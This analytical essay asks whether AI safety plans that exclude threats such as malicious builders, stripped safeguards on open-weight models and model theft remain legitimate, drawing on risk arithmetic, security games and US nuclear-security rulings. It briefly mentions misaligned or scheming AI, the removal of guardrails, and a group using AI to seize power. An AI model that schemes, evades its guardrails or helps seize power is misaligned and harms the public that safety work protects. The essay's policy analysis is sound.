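# Is a safety strategy legitimate if it openly concedes that some threats are uncontrollable?

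## What it means to leave a threat out of a safety plan

Safety plans for artificial intelligence (AI) describe how developers intend to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Like safety plans in other fields, they leave some threats out. For example, researchers may show how to build an AI that will not turn against humanity, but concede that they cannot stop someone from deliberately building one that will. Is a plan with this gap still worth having, and should the people it leaves exposed accept it?

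Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and scientific director of the research organisation LawZero, has proposed a plan of this kind. He discussed it in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in April 2026. His proposed "Scientist AI" would learn to estimate how probable it is that a statement is true, instead of learning what a person would say or like to hear. Developers could first use it as a guardrail that checks the actions another AI proposes and rejects those it predicts to be harmful. Bengio believes that his mathematical work supports a guarantee, under stated conditions, that such an AI will almost never do harm of its own accord. The guarantee does not cover people who use the AI for bad ends, he said, and someone who wants AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail". He therefore thinks that technical safety is not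 sufficient and that the world also needs international agreements.

Bengio had already remarked in *Yoshua Bengio: How Rogue AIs May Arise* that knowing how to build safe superintelligent AI would not tell us how to prevent rogue ones. A LessWrong reader highlighted this remark and added that people rarely discuss the problem as a source of extinction risk. Likewise, Russell (2022) proposed a safer design for AI in *If We Succeed* but admitted he was "less sanguine" about enforcing it.

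### Terms

A threat model specifies which attackers or failures a system should withstand and which it need not. Rescorla and Korver (2003) explain in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for engineers who write Internet standards, that a threat model serves to identify the threats that matter and to rule others "explicitly out of scope". Their own model for the Internet does both by assuming that an attacker controls nearly the whole channel between two computers but has not broken into either one. A threat is out of scope when a plan states, or implies through its definitions, that it does not protect against that threat.

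The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines residual risk roughly as the risk that remains after every required protection is in place. Excluded threats are only part of that risk. A good lock doesn't protect its owner from fire, which it was never meant to stop, or from the rare burglar who can pick it.

Alignment is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Technical plans tend to define alignment by the developer's intentions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against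 the developer's intent, and misuse as a user instructing an AI to cause harm against that intent. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) similarly defines misalignment as a discrepancy between an AI's objectives and those its developers intended.

These definitions leave malicious developers out of the plan without explicitly excluding them. Suppose a developer wants to cause a massacre and builds an AI that faithfully helps. The AI is not misaligned, because it does what its developer intends, and it is not misused, because nobody has acted against the developer's wishes. Shah and colleagues do state that their risk categories are not exhaustive, and other definitions would cover this case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, for example, define malicious use as any use of a system to cause harm intentionally, whoever built it.

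### Five reasons for an exclusion

Planners leave threats out for at least five different reasons, and each can turn out to be mistaken in its own way.

| Reason | Everyday example | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the threat | A farmer cannot stop a hailstorm | Somebody finds a way |
| Someone else is responsible for it | A landlord insures the building and leaves the furniture to the tenant | The other party has not taken on the job |
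| Stopping it costs too much | A newsagent does not pay a night guard to watch over unsold papers | The price falls, or the possible loss grows |
| It is too unlikely | A family in Denmark does not bolt its bookshelves to the wall against earthquakes | New evidence makes it likelier |
| The method does not apply to it | A smoke alarm does not detect burglars | A suitable method exists and nobody uses it |

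Only a threat that nobody can stop is uncontrollable. In the other four cases, somebody could do something about it: another party, a richer one, a more cautious one, or one with a different tool. Even when nobody can prevent a threat, people may be able to reduce the damage, as the farmer can by putting nets over the crop. Rescorla and Korver similarly write that protection is "extraordinarily difficult" once an attacker has taken over a computer, but that designers can still limit the harm.

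Official definitions of risk treatment allow for cost and shared responsibility. Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment*, an overview of these definitions, includes the case in which an organisation accepts a risk because reducing it would cost more than the damage. It also lists options from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000, which include avoiding the activity, removing the source of the risk, sharing the risk with another party, and "retaining the risk by informed choice". That last option suits a company deciding how well to protect its own files, but it fits less well when an AI developer leaves a threat to the general public out of its safety plan, because the developer makes the choice and other people retain most of the risk.

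Plans often give several of these reasons at once, or shift between them. Shah and colleagues set aside accidental mistakes by AI systems mainly because they consider severe harm from them unlikely, though they add that ordinary safety engineering should reduce it further. They set aside structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, because each needs its own approach and because the remedy often requires new norms or institutions. The first reason means that their method does not apply and the second that the job belongs to someone else, so neither implies that the risk is uncontrollable. Bengio's concession about the guardrail combines the same two reasons, since his mathematics does not apply to a person who removes the guardrail and he looks to governments to deal with that person. Russell comes closer to saying that nobody can stop such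 a person. He compares the problem with malicious software, where he finds the record discouraging, but he too leaves open that institutions might one day solve it.

A planner who writes "our method does not apply, and governments should act" points readers to government action as a possible remedy, whereas calling the threat uncontrollable gives everyone else a reason to stop looking for one.

### Who might build the dangerous system

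Much of the disagreement about excluded threats in AI comes from treating quite different malicious builders as if they were the same. A malicious builder is a person, group or state that trains or modifies an AI system to cause serious harm, and there are at least three ways to become one.

The most demanding way for a malicious actor to get an AI without safeguards is to train one from scratch. They would not have to get past another developer's safeguards, and alignment research might even help them, since they also want an AI that follows instructions. The obstacles are money, computing power and skill, and how many people could overcome them depends on how fast costs fall. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio asks readers to consider the possibility that within ten years, without a change in regulation, a midsize company will be able to afford a superhuman AI, and that someone will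 then deliberately instruct one to do something catastrophic.

It is much cheaper to modify an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says such models have sped up research, including safety research at his own group. But he argues that once they have dangerous capabilities, bad actors cannot be stopped from using them, because anyone who has the model can remove its safety measures. The threat he describes becomes uncontrollable only when the developer chooses to release the model, which it could instead have kept private.

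A thief needs neither the budget of a leading laboratory nor a published model. Unlike the other routes, theft has a victim who can take precautions, the developer, so Shah and colleagues include it in their plan. For example, they propose limiting the number of people who can access a model's parameters without anyone else's approval. Such measures may stop a criminal gang but fail against a state attacker, an intruder with the money, skill and patience of a national intelligence or military service. A plan can therefore cover theft in general but exclude theft by the most capable attackers.

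Another threat is the careless builder, who intends no harm but does not take adequate precautions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) distinguishes malicious use from the competitive pressure and organisational failings that lead well-meaning developers into accidents. It also shows how carelessness can help malicious people. A research team might publish a biological AI model in the hope of saving lives, and someone else might use it to make weapons. If many teams could publish such a model, the least cautious one determines whether it is released.

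Alignment research can reduce the danger from careless AI developers in ways that won't work on malicious ones, because people who don't want to cause a disaster may adopt a safe method if it is cheap and convenient, and may obey a law that requires it. If most of the danger comes from carelessness, the objection that a plan "cannot stop bad actors" is weaker than it seems. Working out how much of the danger comes from each group requires evidence, not just definitions.

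### Coherence, legitimacy and credibility

A safety plan with an admitted gap can be judged separately on its coherence, legitimacy and credibility. It is coherent if it still serves its stated aim given what it excludes. It is legitimate if the people it leaves exposed to a risk have good reason to accept the plan. It is credible if people in fact believe the plan and those who put it forward.

Suppose a town council builds a flood wall three metres high and leaves higher floods out of its safety plan. If the river hardly ever rises above the wall, the plan is coherent. It can still lack legitimacy, because the council knows the wall will divert the rare large flood into the next village and hasn't consulted anyone there. It can also lack credibility, because the last wall leaked. Now suppose the council instead publishes the limit, consults the village, pays for an independent inspection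 and insures every house at risk. Residents have good reason to accept this plan, but they don't believe in it because they remember the old wall. Years later, engineers discover that most of the town's floods come up through the ground, which the plan left out. During those years, the plan was legitimate but neither credible nor coherent. If a popular mayor had known about the groundwater and the risk to the village and hidden both, the plan would have had only credibility.

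That kind of legitimacy does not last once the facts are known, since nobody has good reason to keep accepting a wall that does not keep out the water. Coherence has a different weakness, because it depends on how the planner words the aim. Leaving out malicious people does not matter if Bengio's aim is an AI that does no harm of its own accord, but it leaves a large gap if the aim is to keep humanity safe from AI, which is why he adds treaties to the mathematics. Almost any plan becomes coherent if its makers narrow its aim far enough, so it helps to compare the aim in the technical section with the one in the introduction.

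### Four tests

Whether an exclusion is acceptable depends partly on whether it is disclosed where people who rely on the plan will see it. Rescorla and Korver require Internet standards to state which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)", and ask that they explain plainly what risk users and operators still bear once the protections are in place. The statement belongs in the standard itself, where the engineers who implement it will read it. An exclusion that follows only from a definition is therefore poorly disclosed, even if the definition is public.

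Another test is whether someone else is answerable for the threat. Writing that governments or other companies should deal with it is easier than finding a body that has accepted the duty and has the means to carry it out. The Internet guidance similarly requires authors to specify which protections they expect from other layers of the network, rather than simply assume that those layers will provide security. Shah and colleagues call governance at least as important as technical work and hope to help build agreement on common standards, which is sensible but does not by itself make anyone answerable.

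The rest of the plan must also still help. A guardrail that prevents accidents saves lives even if a murderer could remove it, provided that the murderer's success does not cancel out the benefit. Shah and colleagues weaken their own case by noting that if only one developer protects its models, an adversary can switch to a less secure system, and that if an incautious developer races ahead, the others' restraint may achieve little. The rest of the plan may then do almost nothing to stop a determined attacker, even if it prevents many accidents.

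Finally, does anyone review the exclusion when the facts change? Arkko and Farrell later drafted additions to the 2003 Internet guidance that revisited which threats it had ruled in and out. In AI, the facts can change because a plan succeeds. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid loss of control. Progress on that threat had made a seizure of power, which the plan left out, a larger share of the remaining risk.

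No single kind of evidence can settle all four tests. Formal reasoning can show when partial protection is worthwhile, but only from assumed probabilities. Court rulings show which reasons judges accept for excluding a threat, for instance when a reactor's owner need not protect it against enemy attack, and whom the law holds responsible instead. Past accidents are the best evidence of what happens when an excluded event occurs anyway, although they are few and each was unusual in some way. Controlled experiments can isolate how admitting a limit affects trust, but usually with far less at stake than in a real disaster. The texts of AI safety plans show what companies disclose and what reviews they promise, but much less about whether they keep those promises. Observing the excluded threat helps to show whether it is still as rare or as uncontrollable as the planners supposed, though successful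 attackers have good reason to stay hidden. Surveys can measure a plan's credibility but not its legitimacy, because people may trust a plan they have no good reason to accept, or reject one they should accept.

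## How much partial protection is worth

Suppose that two dangers threaten the same people over the same period. A safety plan covers one of them, which has probability a, and excludes the other, which has probability b. If the dangers are independent, people escape both with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so the total risk is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

If the plan cuts a to a smaller value a′, the total risk falls by

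(1 − b)(a − a′).

The factor (1 − b) appears because preventing one disaster helps only if the other does not happen anyway.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, and alignment research cuts it to 1%. There is also a 5% chance that a malicious builder causes one, which the research doesn't affect. Total risk falls from 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5% to 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95%. The same research would reduce total risk by less if the risk from malicious builders were higher.

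| Excluded danger (b) | Total risk before | Total risk after | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.95% | 8.55 |
| 30% | 37% | 30.7% | 6.3 |
| 60% | 64% | 60.4% | 3.6 |

The reduction shrinks as b grows, but it reaches zero only if the excluded disaster is certain. So the fact that one threat is uncontrollable is not, on its own, a reason against controlling another. A critic has to show that the protection takes too many resources, that it makes the excluded danger worse, or that attackers will bypass it.

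Even partial protection can be worth a high cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1% risk of extinction from AI over ten years and asks how much a society should spend if money can remove only part of it. If half the risk is removable, the best level of spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP a year. If only a fifth is removable, it is still 5.9%, although that lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.93%. These figures are high because US agencies value a life at about $10 million. But when Jones lowers the removable share to a tenth, the best policy is to spend nothing. Spending nothing is also best in a third of his simulations, which vary the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending.

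The formula also shows that reducing the larger danger helps more. If a is 10% and b is 60%, taking one percentage point off a lowers total risk by 0.4 points, while taking one point off b lowers it by 0.9. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give a more extreme case. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is more than 4% × 80%. They asked 2,072 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. The typical participant spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. A planner with the same habit would keep funding familiar work after work on a neglected danger had become the better investment.

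This effect is weak when all the dangers are small. In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed with a reader that for risks below about 10%, one can roughly add up the reductions. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, raising the first chance slightly is worth only 10% more than raising the second by the same amount.

Health economists have drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) point out in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* that "an individual cannot die twice", so a measles vaccine is worth more to a child who will not die of malaria. They conclude that programmes against different diseases make each other more valuable. For AI, a treaty that cut the danger from malicious builders from 60% to 30% would raise the value of the alignment research in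 the table from 3.6 points to 6.3. Alignment researchers therefore have a reason to want somebody to work on the threat their own research doesn't address.

These calculations assume that the two dangers are independent, which is doubtful for AI because both probably grow as AI becomes more capable. Suppose that a malicious builder succeeds only in circumstances where a misaligned AI would also have caused a catastrophe. With a at 10% and b at 5%, total risk is then 10%, and cutting a to 1% leaves it at 5% or slightly more. The research therefore reduces total risk by about five percentage points, compared with 8.55 if the dangers were independent.

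### When protection makes the excluded danger worse

Protective work can raise b. For example, a method that makes AI follow its developer's instructions more reliably might also help a developer who wants to use AI to kill people. We would need evidence to know whether this happens in practice, but the formula shows how large the effect would have to be.

Let b rise to b′ as a falls to a′. The work lowers total risk as long as people are more likely to escape both dangers than before:

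(1 − a′)(1 − b′) > (1 − a)(1 − b).

Solving for b′ gives the condition

b′ < 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) / (1 − a′).

If a falls from 10% to 1% and b starts at 5%, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.855/0.99, or about 13.6%. The excluded danger would have to grow to more than two and a half times its original size before the research did net harm. If b starts at 60%, the limit is 63.6%, so a rise of less than four points cancels the whole benefit. Anyone who thinks malicious builders are the main danger should therefore worry much more about side effects than someone who thinks such builders are a minor danger.

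*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety researchers report their work's effects on capabilities alongside its effects on safety, "so as to demonstrate a reduction in total risk". Making a model more truthful, for example, may also make it more capable in general, which can bring other dangers closer.

Side effects can also undo part of the reduction in *a* itself. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, which is called risk compensation. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies racing to build highly advanced AI. Making safety research 25% more productive would have cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies had kept the same pace. But they put more of their computing power into capability research, and the risk fell only to 66%. Across the improvements he tested, faster racing cancelled 26–34%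 of the gain. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of competition between states, finds that risk compensation can even reverse the benefit if competitors had been holding back from the riskiest technologies. Both results come from models, and neither establishes how real companies or governments would respond. The forum post *notes on risk compensation*, which discusses AI companies, also offers the logic as a tool for thinking and does not argue that it applies in any particular field.

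Rules that cover only some of the people involved can have a similar effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a company that builds a general-purpose model and others that adapt it for particular uses. If a regulator sets a weak safety standard for the adapters alone, the original company can spend less on safety, knowing that the adapters must make up the difference, and the finished product can be less safe than it would be with no rule. Suitable standards for both the original company and the adapters avoid this and can leave both better off.

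A more radical objection is that the two-danger formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad. *AI Safety* (2024) compares some safety measures to equipment that helps a climber reach a height from which a fall would seriously injure her. If a measure only postpones failure until AI is more powerful, it makes the eventual failure worse. This objection holds if failure is inevitable, but it is much weaker if the measure might prevent failure altogether, or if people use the extra time to learn how to make stronger systems safe.

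### Attackers who choose their route

Attackers, unlike accidents, look for gaps in a plan. For example, a burglar might have time to try only one of a house's two doors, with a 50% chance of getting through the front and a 40% chance at the back. If the owner fits a better lock to the front door and cuts his chance there to 10%, the burglar will try the back instead, so his best chance falls only from 50% to 40%. A cheaper lock that cut his chance at the front to 40% would have given the owner the same benefit.

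If the burglar can try both doors and the attempts are independent, the two-danger formula applies again. The better lock then lowers his chance of getting in from 70% to 46%, a drop of 24 points instead of ten. Displacement reduces the benefit of partial protection most when an attacker gets few attempts and knows which route is easiest.

Researchers study this problem with Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a strategy and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes their use by real security forces as among the most successful applications of game theory. For example, a guard divides her time between two buildings, from which a thief could take 10 and 5 units of loot. He gets nothing if she is there. If she always guards the richer building, he takes 5 from the other. If she spends two-thirds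 of her time at the richer building, he can expect only 3⅓ from either, and she cannot do better.

If there is also a shed containing 3 units of loot, the guard should ignore it completely, because even unguarded it is worth less to the thief than the buildings. Leaving a target unprotected is therefore sound against an intelligent attacker if that target is still his worst option, but not if it is the one he would most like to take.

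Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* also considers the attacker's costs. In the model, a defender can make the attacker give up if her effort costs little relative to what she stands to lose. If the attacker's effort costs less relative to what he stands to gain, the defender has to do everything she can and the attacker keeps trying. This helps explain why a precaution that discourages criminals may not discourage a state attacker, who has a larger budget and may value success more.

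The two-door model fits people who want to misuse somebody else's AI, because they can switch to a less protected one. Better safeguards at one company therefore protect the public only up to the level of the easiest alternative. The model also fits theft, because a thief can target the developer with the worst security. It fits less well for someone training an AI from scratch, who doesn't have to get past another developer's defences. The danger from that person and the danger from a well-meaning developer's misaligned AI largely add up, as in the two-danger formula.

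### The least protected part

Sometimes everybody's safety depends on whoever does least. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called such cases weakest-link public goods and contrasted them with best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts (*From weakest-link to best-shot*, 1983). Varian uses city walls as an example. If a wall is only as good as its lowest section, the city's survival depends on the builder who does least, but if the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on whoever builds that one.

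Finding a reliable AI alignment method is close to a best-shot good, because one team can find it and others can copy it. Using the method is closer to a weakest-link good, at least if a single uncontrolled AI could cause a global catastrophe. So even a very good method may do little for safety until the least careful developer adopts it.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest links. People tend to contribute too little to public goods because they hope others will do the work, but nobody can rely on others when their own share sets the limit. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot ones. But this reasoning assumes that every contributor wants the good. A malicious builder wants the wall to fall, so the optimism applies only to careless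 builders, who would also suffer from a disaster.

Even careless builders become harder to manage as their number grows. Varian shows that when people differ in how burdensome they find precautions, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable with each additional member, because the group is more likely to include someone who finds them very burdensome. Risk also rises with the number of racing companies in Gan's work, but the reason is that each company hurries more when it has more rivals. He estimates the risk at 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

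In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slows to the pace that would be best for the industry, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three lowers it to 6%. One company's restraint therefore achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does, because each company adds its own share of the danger. It would achieve nothing in a pure weakest-link world. How close AI comes to that case depends on whether one careless builder is enough to cause a catastrophe, or whether others could contain the damage.

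### What a security proof promises

Every security proof in cryptography excludes some threats, and cryptographers accept this. They typically begin a proof by stating what the attacker can do. For example, he might be able to intercept every encrypted message and get messages of his choice encrypted, using any realistic amount of computing power. They then define a successful attack, such as doing noticeably better than chance at telling which of two known messages was encrypted. Finally, they show that any attacker who succeeded could also solve a mathematical problem they believe to be intractable, such as factoring very large numbers.

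If that belief is correct, no attacker with those powers can succeed, even with a method nobody has thought of yet. The proof offers no protection against someone who steals the key or bribes the recipient. A sufficiently large quantum computer could factor the numbers, and the proof would then be useless, though still valid.

Even the strongest guarantees have limits. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a message encrypted with a one-time pad reveals nothing about its content except its length, however much computing power an eavesdropper has. The key must be random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused. This guarantee does not cover tampering. An attacker who can alter the message in transit could still change a payment of $100 to $900 if he knows the original amount and where it appears in the message.

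These exclusions are respectable because they are precise. An engineer who reads that the proof assumes a secret key knows that she must protect the key. Critics can also check whether real attackers have powers that the proof excludes. Some encryption methods were secure against eavesdroppers, but attackers could read encrypted messages by sending altered versions to a server and studying its error messages. Cryptographers had already defined a stronger kind of security that covers such attacks, and newer systems use methods that meet it.

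Bengio's proposed guarantee for Scientist AI also holds only under stated conditions, and it does not extend to a person who removes the guardrail. In the two-danger formula, it would bring *a* close to zero and leave *b* unchanged. But it is harder to verify that a trained AI meets the conditions of a theorem than that an encryption program does, so some of the danger that the guarantee appears to cover might remain. A developer who calls an AI "provably safe" without naming the conditions claims more than the proof supports, as does a salesman who calls an encrypted phone "unhackable".

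### Unknown probabilities and other people's risks

None of these models can supply the real values of a and b. Gan took his 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he repeated the calculation with 25%, the benefit of a common rule fell from 69 percentage points to 21. He also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%, while Jones started from 1%. These figures refer to different events and periods, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they give a planner little guidance. They help even less with b, because Gan's figure is for misalignment and Jones combines malicious use and loss of control in a single number.

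The formula also doesn't determine who may impose b on others. If the research in the first example raises the excluded danger from 5% to 11%, total risk still falls, from 14.5% to 11.9%, so the work passes the break-even test. If everyone faces both dangers equally, everyone is safer. But a smaller disaster might not affect everyone. The covered danger might fall mainly on the developer's customers, and the excluded one on people in another country who never use its products. Those people's risk has more than doubled, and the lower total gives them no reason to accept the increase.

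## What courts have decided about excluded threats

In 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed civilian reactors, adopted a rule that a company that wants to build a reactor need not protect it against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person" (10 CFR 50.13, in FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). Judges in the United States and Germany have since had to decide when the authorities may identify a danger and still leave people exposed to it.

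### A reactor within reach of Cuba

Florida Power & Light planned two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, feared that Cuba might bomb them and asked to question the company about this at the licensing hearing. He argued that the relevant risk was an attack at any time between 1970 and 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running, rather than an attack in 1967. The Atomic Energy Commission told the hearing board not to consider the subject. Siegel, representing himself, then challenged the permits and the new rule in *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Comm'n & United States of Am* (1968), published by the legal database Syfert.

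The Commission gave three reasons for its rule. First, a civilian company cannot predict how an enemy would attack or design a plant to withstand every modern weapon. Second, Americans rely on the armed forces for defence and share the risk of attack as a nation. Third, much of the relevant information is secret, so a public hearing is a bad place to discuss it.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed that the Commission could make this choice. Congress had told the Commission to protect "the common defense and security" and the health and safety of the public, and the judges concluded that Congress was thinking of industrial accidents, stolen nuclear material and disloyal staff. An applicant therefore had to show that the public was safe from "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not that the plant could survive whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have in 1984.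 The Commission believed this requirement would have stifled civilian nuclear power altogether, and the judges thought it unlikely that Congress had wanted that.

Two of the five reasons for an exclusion apply here. The company cannot stop a bomber, and somebody else has the job of doing so. The second reason matters more, because the armed forces have a legal duty to defend the country and the means to try.

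The judges held only that Congress had allowed the exclusion. They did not find that Turkey Point was safe from bombers, or require the Commission to check that anyone had a plan to defend it. At the time, the army kept anti-aircraft missiles in south Florida, a legacy of the Cuban missile crisis. It closed those batteries in 1979, after the reactors had been running for about six years. Fighter aircraft remained at the nearby Homestead base, but the ruling did not require anyone to check whether they were enough.

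The decision also meant that Siegel had no right to cross-examine anybody about enemy attack, because the Commission could treat it as irrelevant. He could send written comments on the rule, and the Commission offered to hear him in person, but he did not accept. An exclusion of this kind frees the builder from guarding against a danger, and it also stops neighbours from using the hearing to test whether the exclusion is sensible.

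### What a private guard can stop

The rule left a gap for attacks short of war. Soldiers would probably arrive too late to stop a few saboteurs with rifles, for example. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing, filled this gap with the design-basis threat, the strongest attack that a plant's own guards must be able to repel.

*Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, traces how the NRC expanded the design-basis threat. The first version covered attackers with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. In 1994, after an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the vehicle bombing of the World Trade Center the year before, the NRC added vehicle bombs. The industry objected that the enemy rule excused it from defending against them. The NRC replied that installing a vehicle barrier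 is far more practical than stopping a missile. It later added that the design-basis threat depends on what attackers can do, whoever sponsors them. This boundary is easier to apply than the word "enemy" because a guard facing an armed intruder cannot find out who sent him.

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to strengthen their security. In April 2003 it raised the design-basis threat to the largest one "against which a regulated private guard force should be expected to defend", according to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 then required the NRC to consider twelve factors in a further revision, including suicide attacks, large explosive devices and threats from the air. The revised rule of 2007 covers cyberattacks and attackers who are willing to die, may come in several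 teams from several directions, and may use boats or combine a vehicle bomb with another assault. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret.

Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service argued that the threat still left out weapons that terrorists use, such as rocket-propelled grenades. A staff proposal to strengthen the secret part failed in January 2009, when the NRC's commissioners split 2–2. Guards may also fail to defeat an attack that the threat includes. The NRC carried out 23 inspections with mock attacks in 2012, and in one exercise the attackers simulated destroying or damaging a complete set of vital components.

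The 2007 rule left out attacks from the air. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, together with the state of New York and the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, who live near California's Diablo Canyon plant. They wanted the NRC to at least consider passive defences such as "beamhenge", a shield of steel beams and cables around key buildings.

Two of the three judges sided with the NRC. They reasoned that guards can fight people who drive through a gate, but only anti-aircraft weapons can stop an airliner in flight, and private guards properly don't have them. Other federal agencies control the airspace, and the NRC had held exercises with them for this scenario. It had also ordered plants to prepare for the fires and explosions that a crash would cause. The judges held that relying on another agency to deal with a risk is different from ignoring it. In a footnote, they also limited the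 older ruling in *Siegel*, which had given the Commission very broad discretion to ignore enemy attack and sabotage. They wrote that this discretion "would not apply today", because Congress had since told the NRC to consider particular threats and the NRC had made its design-basis threats part of adequate protection.

Under an earlier decision, the NRC cannot consider cost when it decides how much protection is "adequate", though it can when it requires more than that. The objectors suspected that the standard of "what a private guard can reasonably be expected to stop" was a way of considering cost anyway. The majority answered that the standard was based on practicality and the division of work between companies and government, and that maintaining a private "standing army" would raise feasibility problems. This answer is not entirely convincing, because a larger guard force is nearly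 always feasible at some price, so "impractical" can mean "too expensive".

Judge Sidney Thomas dissented. He accepted that the NRC could divide the work between private and public forces, but not that it had justified leaving out aircraft. Several studies in the record, some commissioned by the NRC, warned that an air crash could cause serious damage. The NRC did not mention these and relied on newer, more reassuring studies, which it had not shown to the judges even in redacted form. He also could not see why the NRC required barriers against truck bombs but would not consider barriers against airliners. The NRC, he wrote, "owes the public a rational and reasonable explanation".

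By then the NRC had partly addressed the concern in a separate 2009 rule. It requires designers of new reactors to show that after an airliner crash the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, and that spent fuel would remain protected. The rule does not apply to existing reactors.

### The rules in 2026

The American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* reports that the aircraft rule, which provides that protection, will expire on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it after asking the public about its costs and benefits.

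The NRC is also rewriting its security rules, under a 2025 executive order from President Trump. Its proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), keeps the design-basis threat but changes how plants may meet it:

- Owners could decide for themselves how many armed responders they need, where the current minimum is ten.
- They could rely on the police or other outside forces, though an owner relying on them entirely would need the NRC's approval first.
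- Guards would have to prevent a release of radiation above set doses, instead of preventing serious damage to the reactor core as such.
- A plant whose design alone would keep any release below those doses, with no help from guards or operators, would be exempt from most of the physical-security requirements.

The NRC estimates that the change would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC's announcement (2026) that the change focuses on credible risks "without compromising security". Edwin Lyman, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), thinks the change is simply meant to save owners money. He warns that guards would no longer have to prevent a release worse than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, and that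 police officers have other duties and less suitable training.

Separately, the NRC's commissioners decided in April that the agency will stop running mock attacks itself by 2028. Owners will then conduct the exercises while the NRC observes, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

This makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether anyone can stop the threats on the included list, though it adds none to the excluded list. A small reactor that cannot release much radiation may well be safe with fewer guards, and the NRC could prevent the worst abuses by examining each request carefully. But an owner who saves money on guards and also runs the test of those guards has a conflict of interest.

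The security proposal was not yet in force in late 2026. Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported at the end of October that the first major reactor rule finalised under the order concerned test data from government reactor projects. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the expected date for the final security rule.

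### Must the authorities study an attack they will not defend against?

An agency that doesn't require protection against a threat might still have to tell the public what the threat could do. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, US agencies must study the environmental effects of major decisions and publish the results, but the act doesn't require a particular decision. Two appeals courts disagreed about whether licensing a nuclear facility requires a study of terrorism.

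The first case began when Pacific Gas and Electric applied to store spent fuel in up to 140 casks at Diablo Canyon. The Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) lists the NRC's four reasons for refusing to study an attack on the casks. The NRC argued that an attack was too remote from the decision to license the storage site, that nobody could calculate its probability, that the National Environmental Policy Act does not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public process is the wrong place for security secrets.

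The judges found these reasons insufficient. According to the Justice Department's brief, *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, they asked whether an attack was so "remote and highly speculative" that the NRC could leave it out. It was difficult for the NRC to argue this while spending heavily to prevent an attack. The judges also thought that the NRC could describe a risk without quantifying it, and that secrecy could limit what it published but did not excuse it from doing the analysis.

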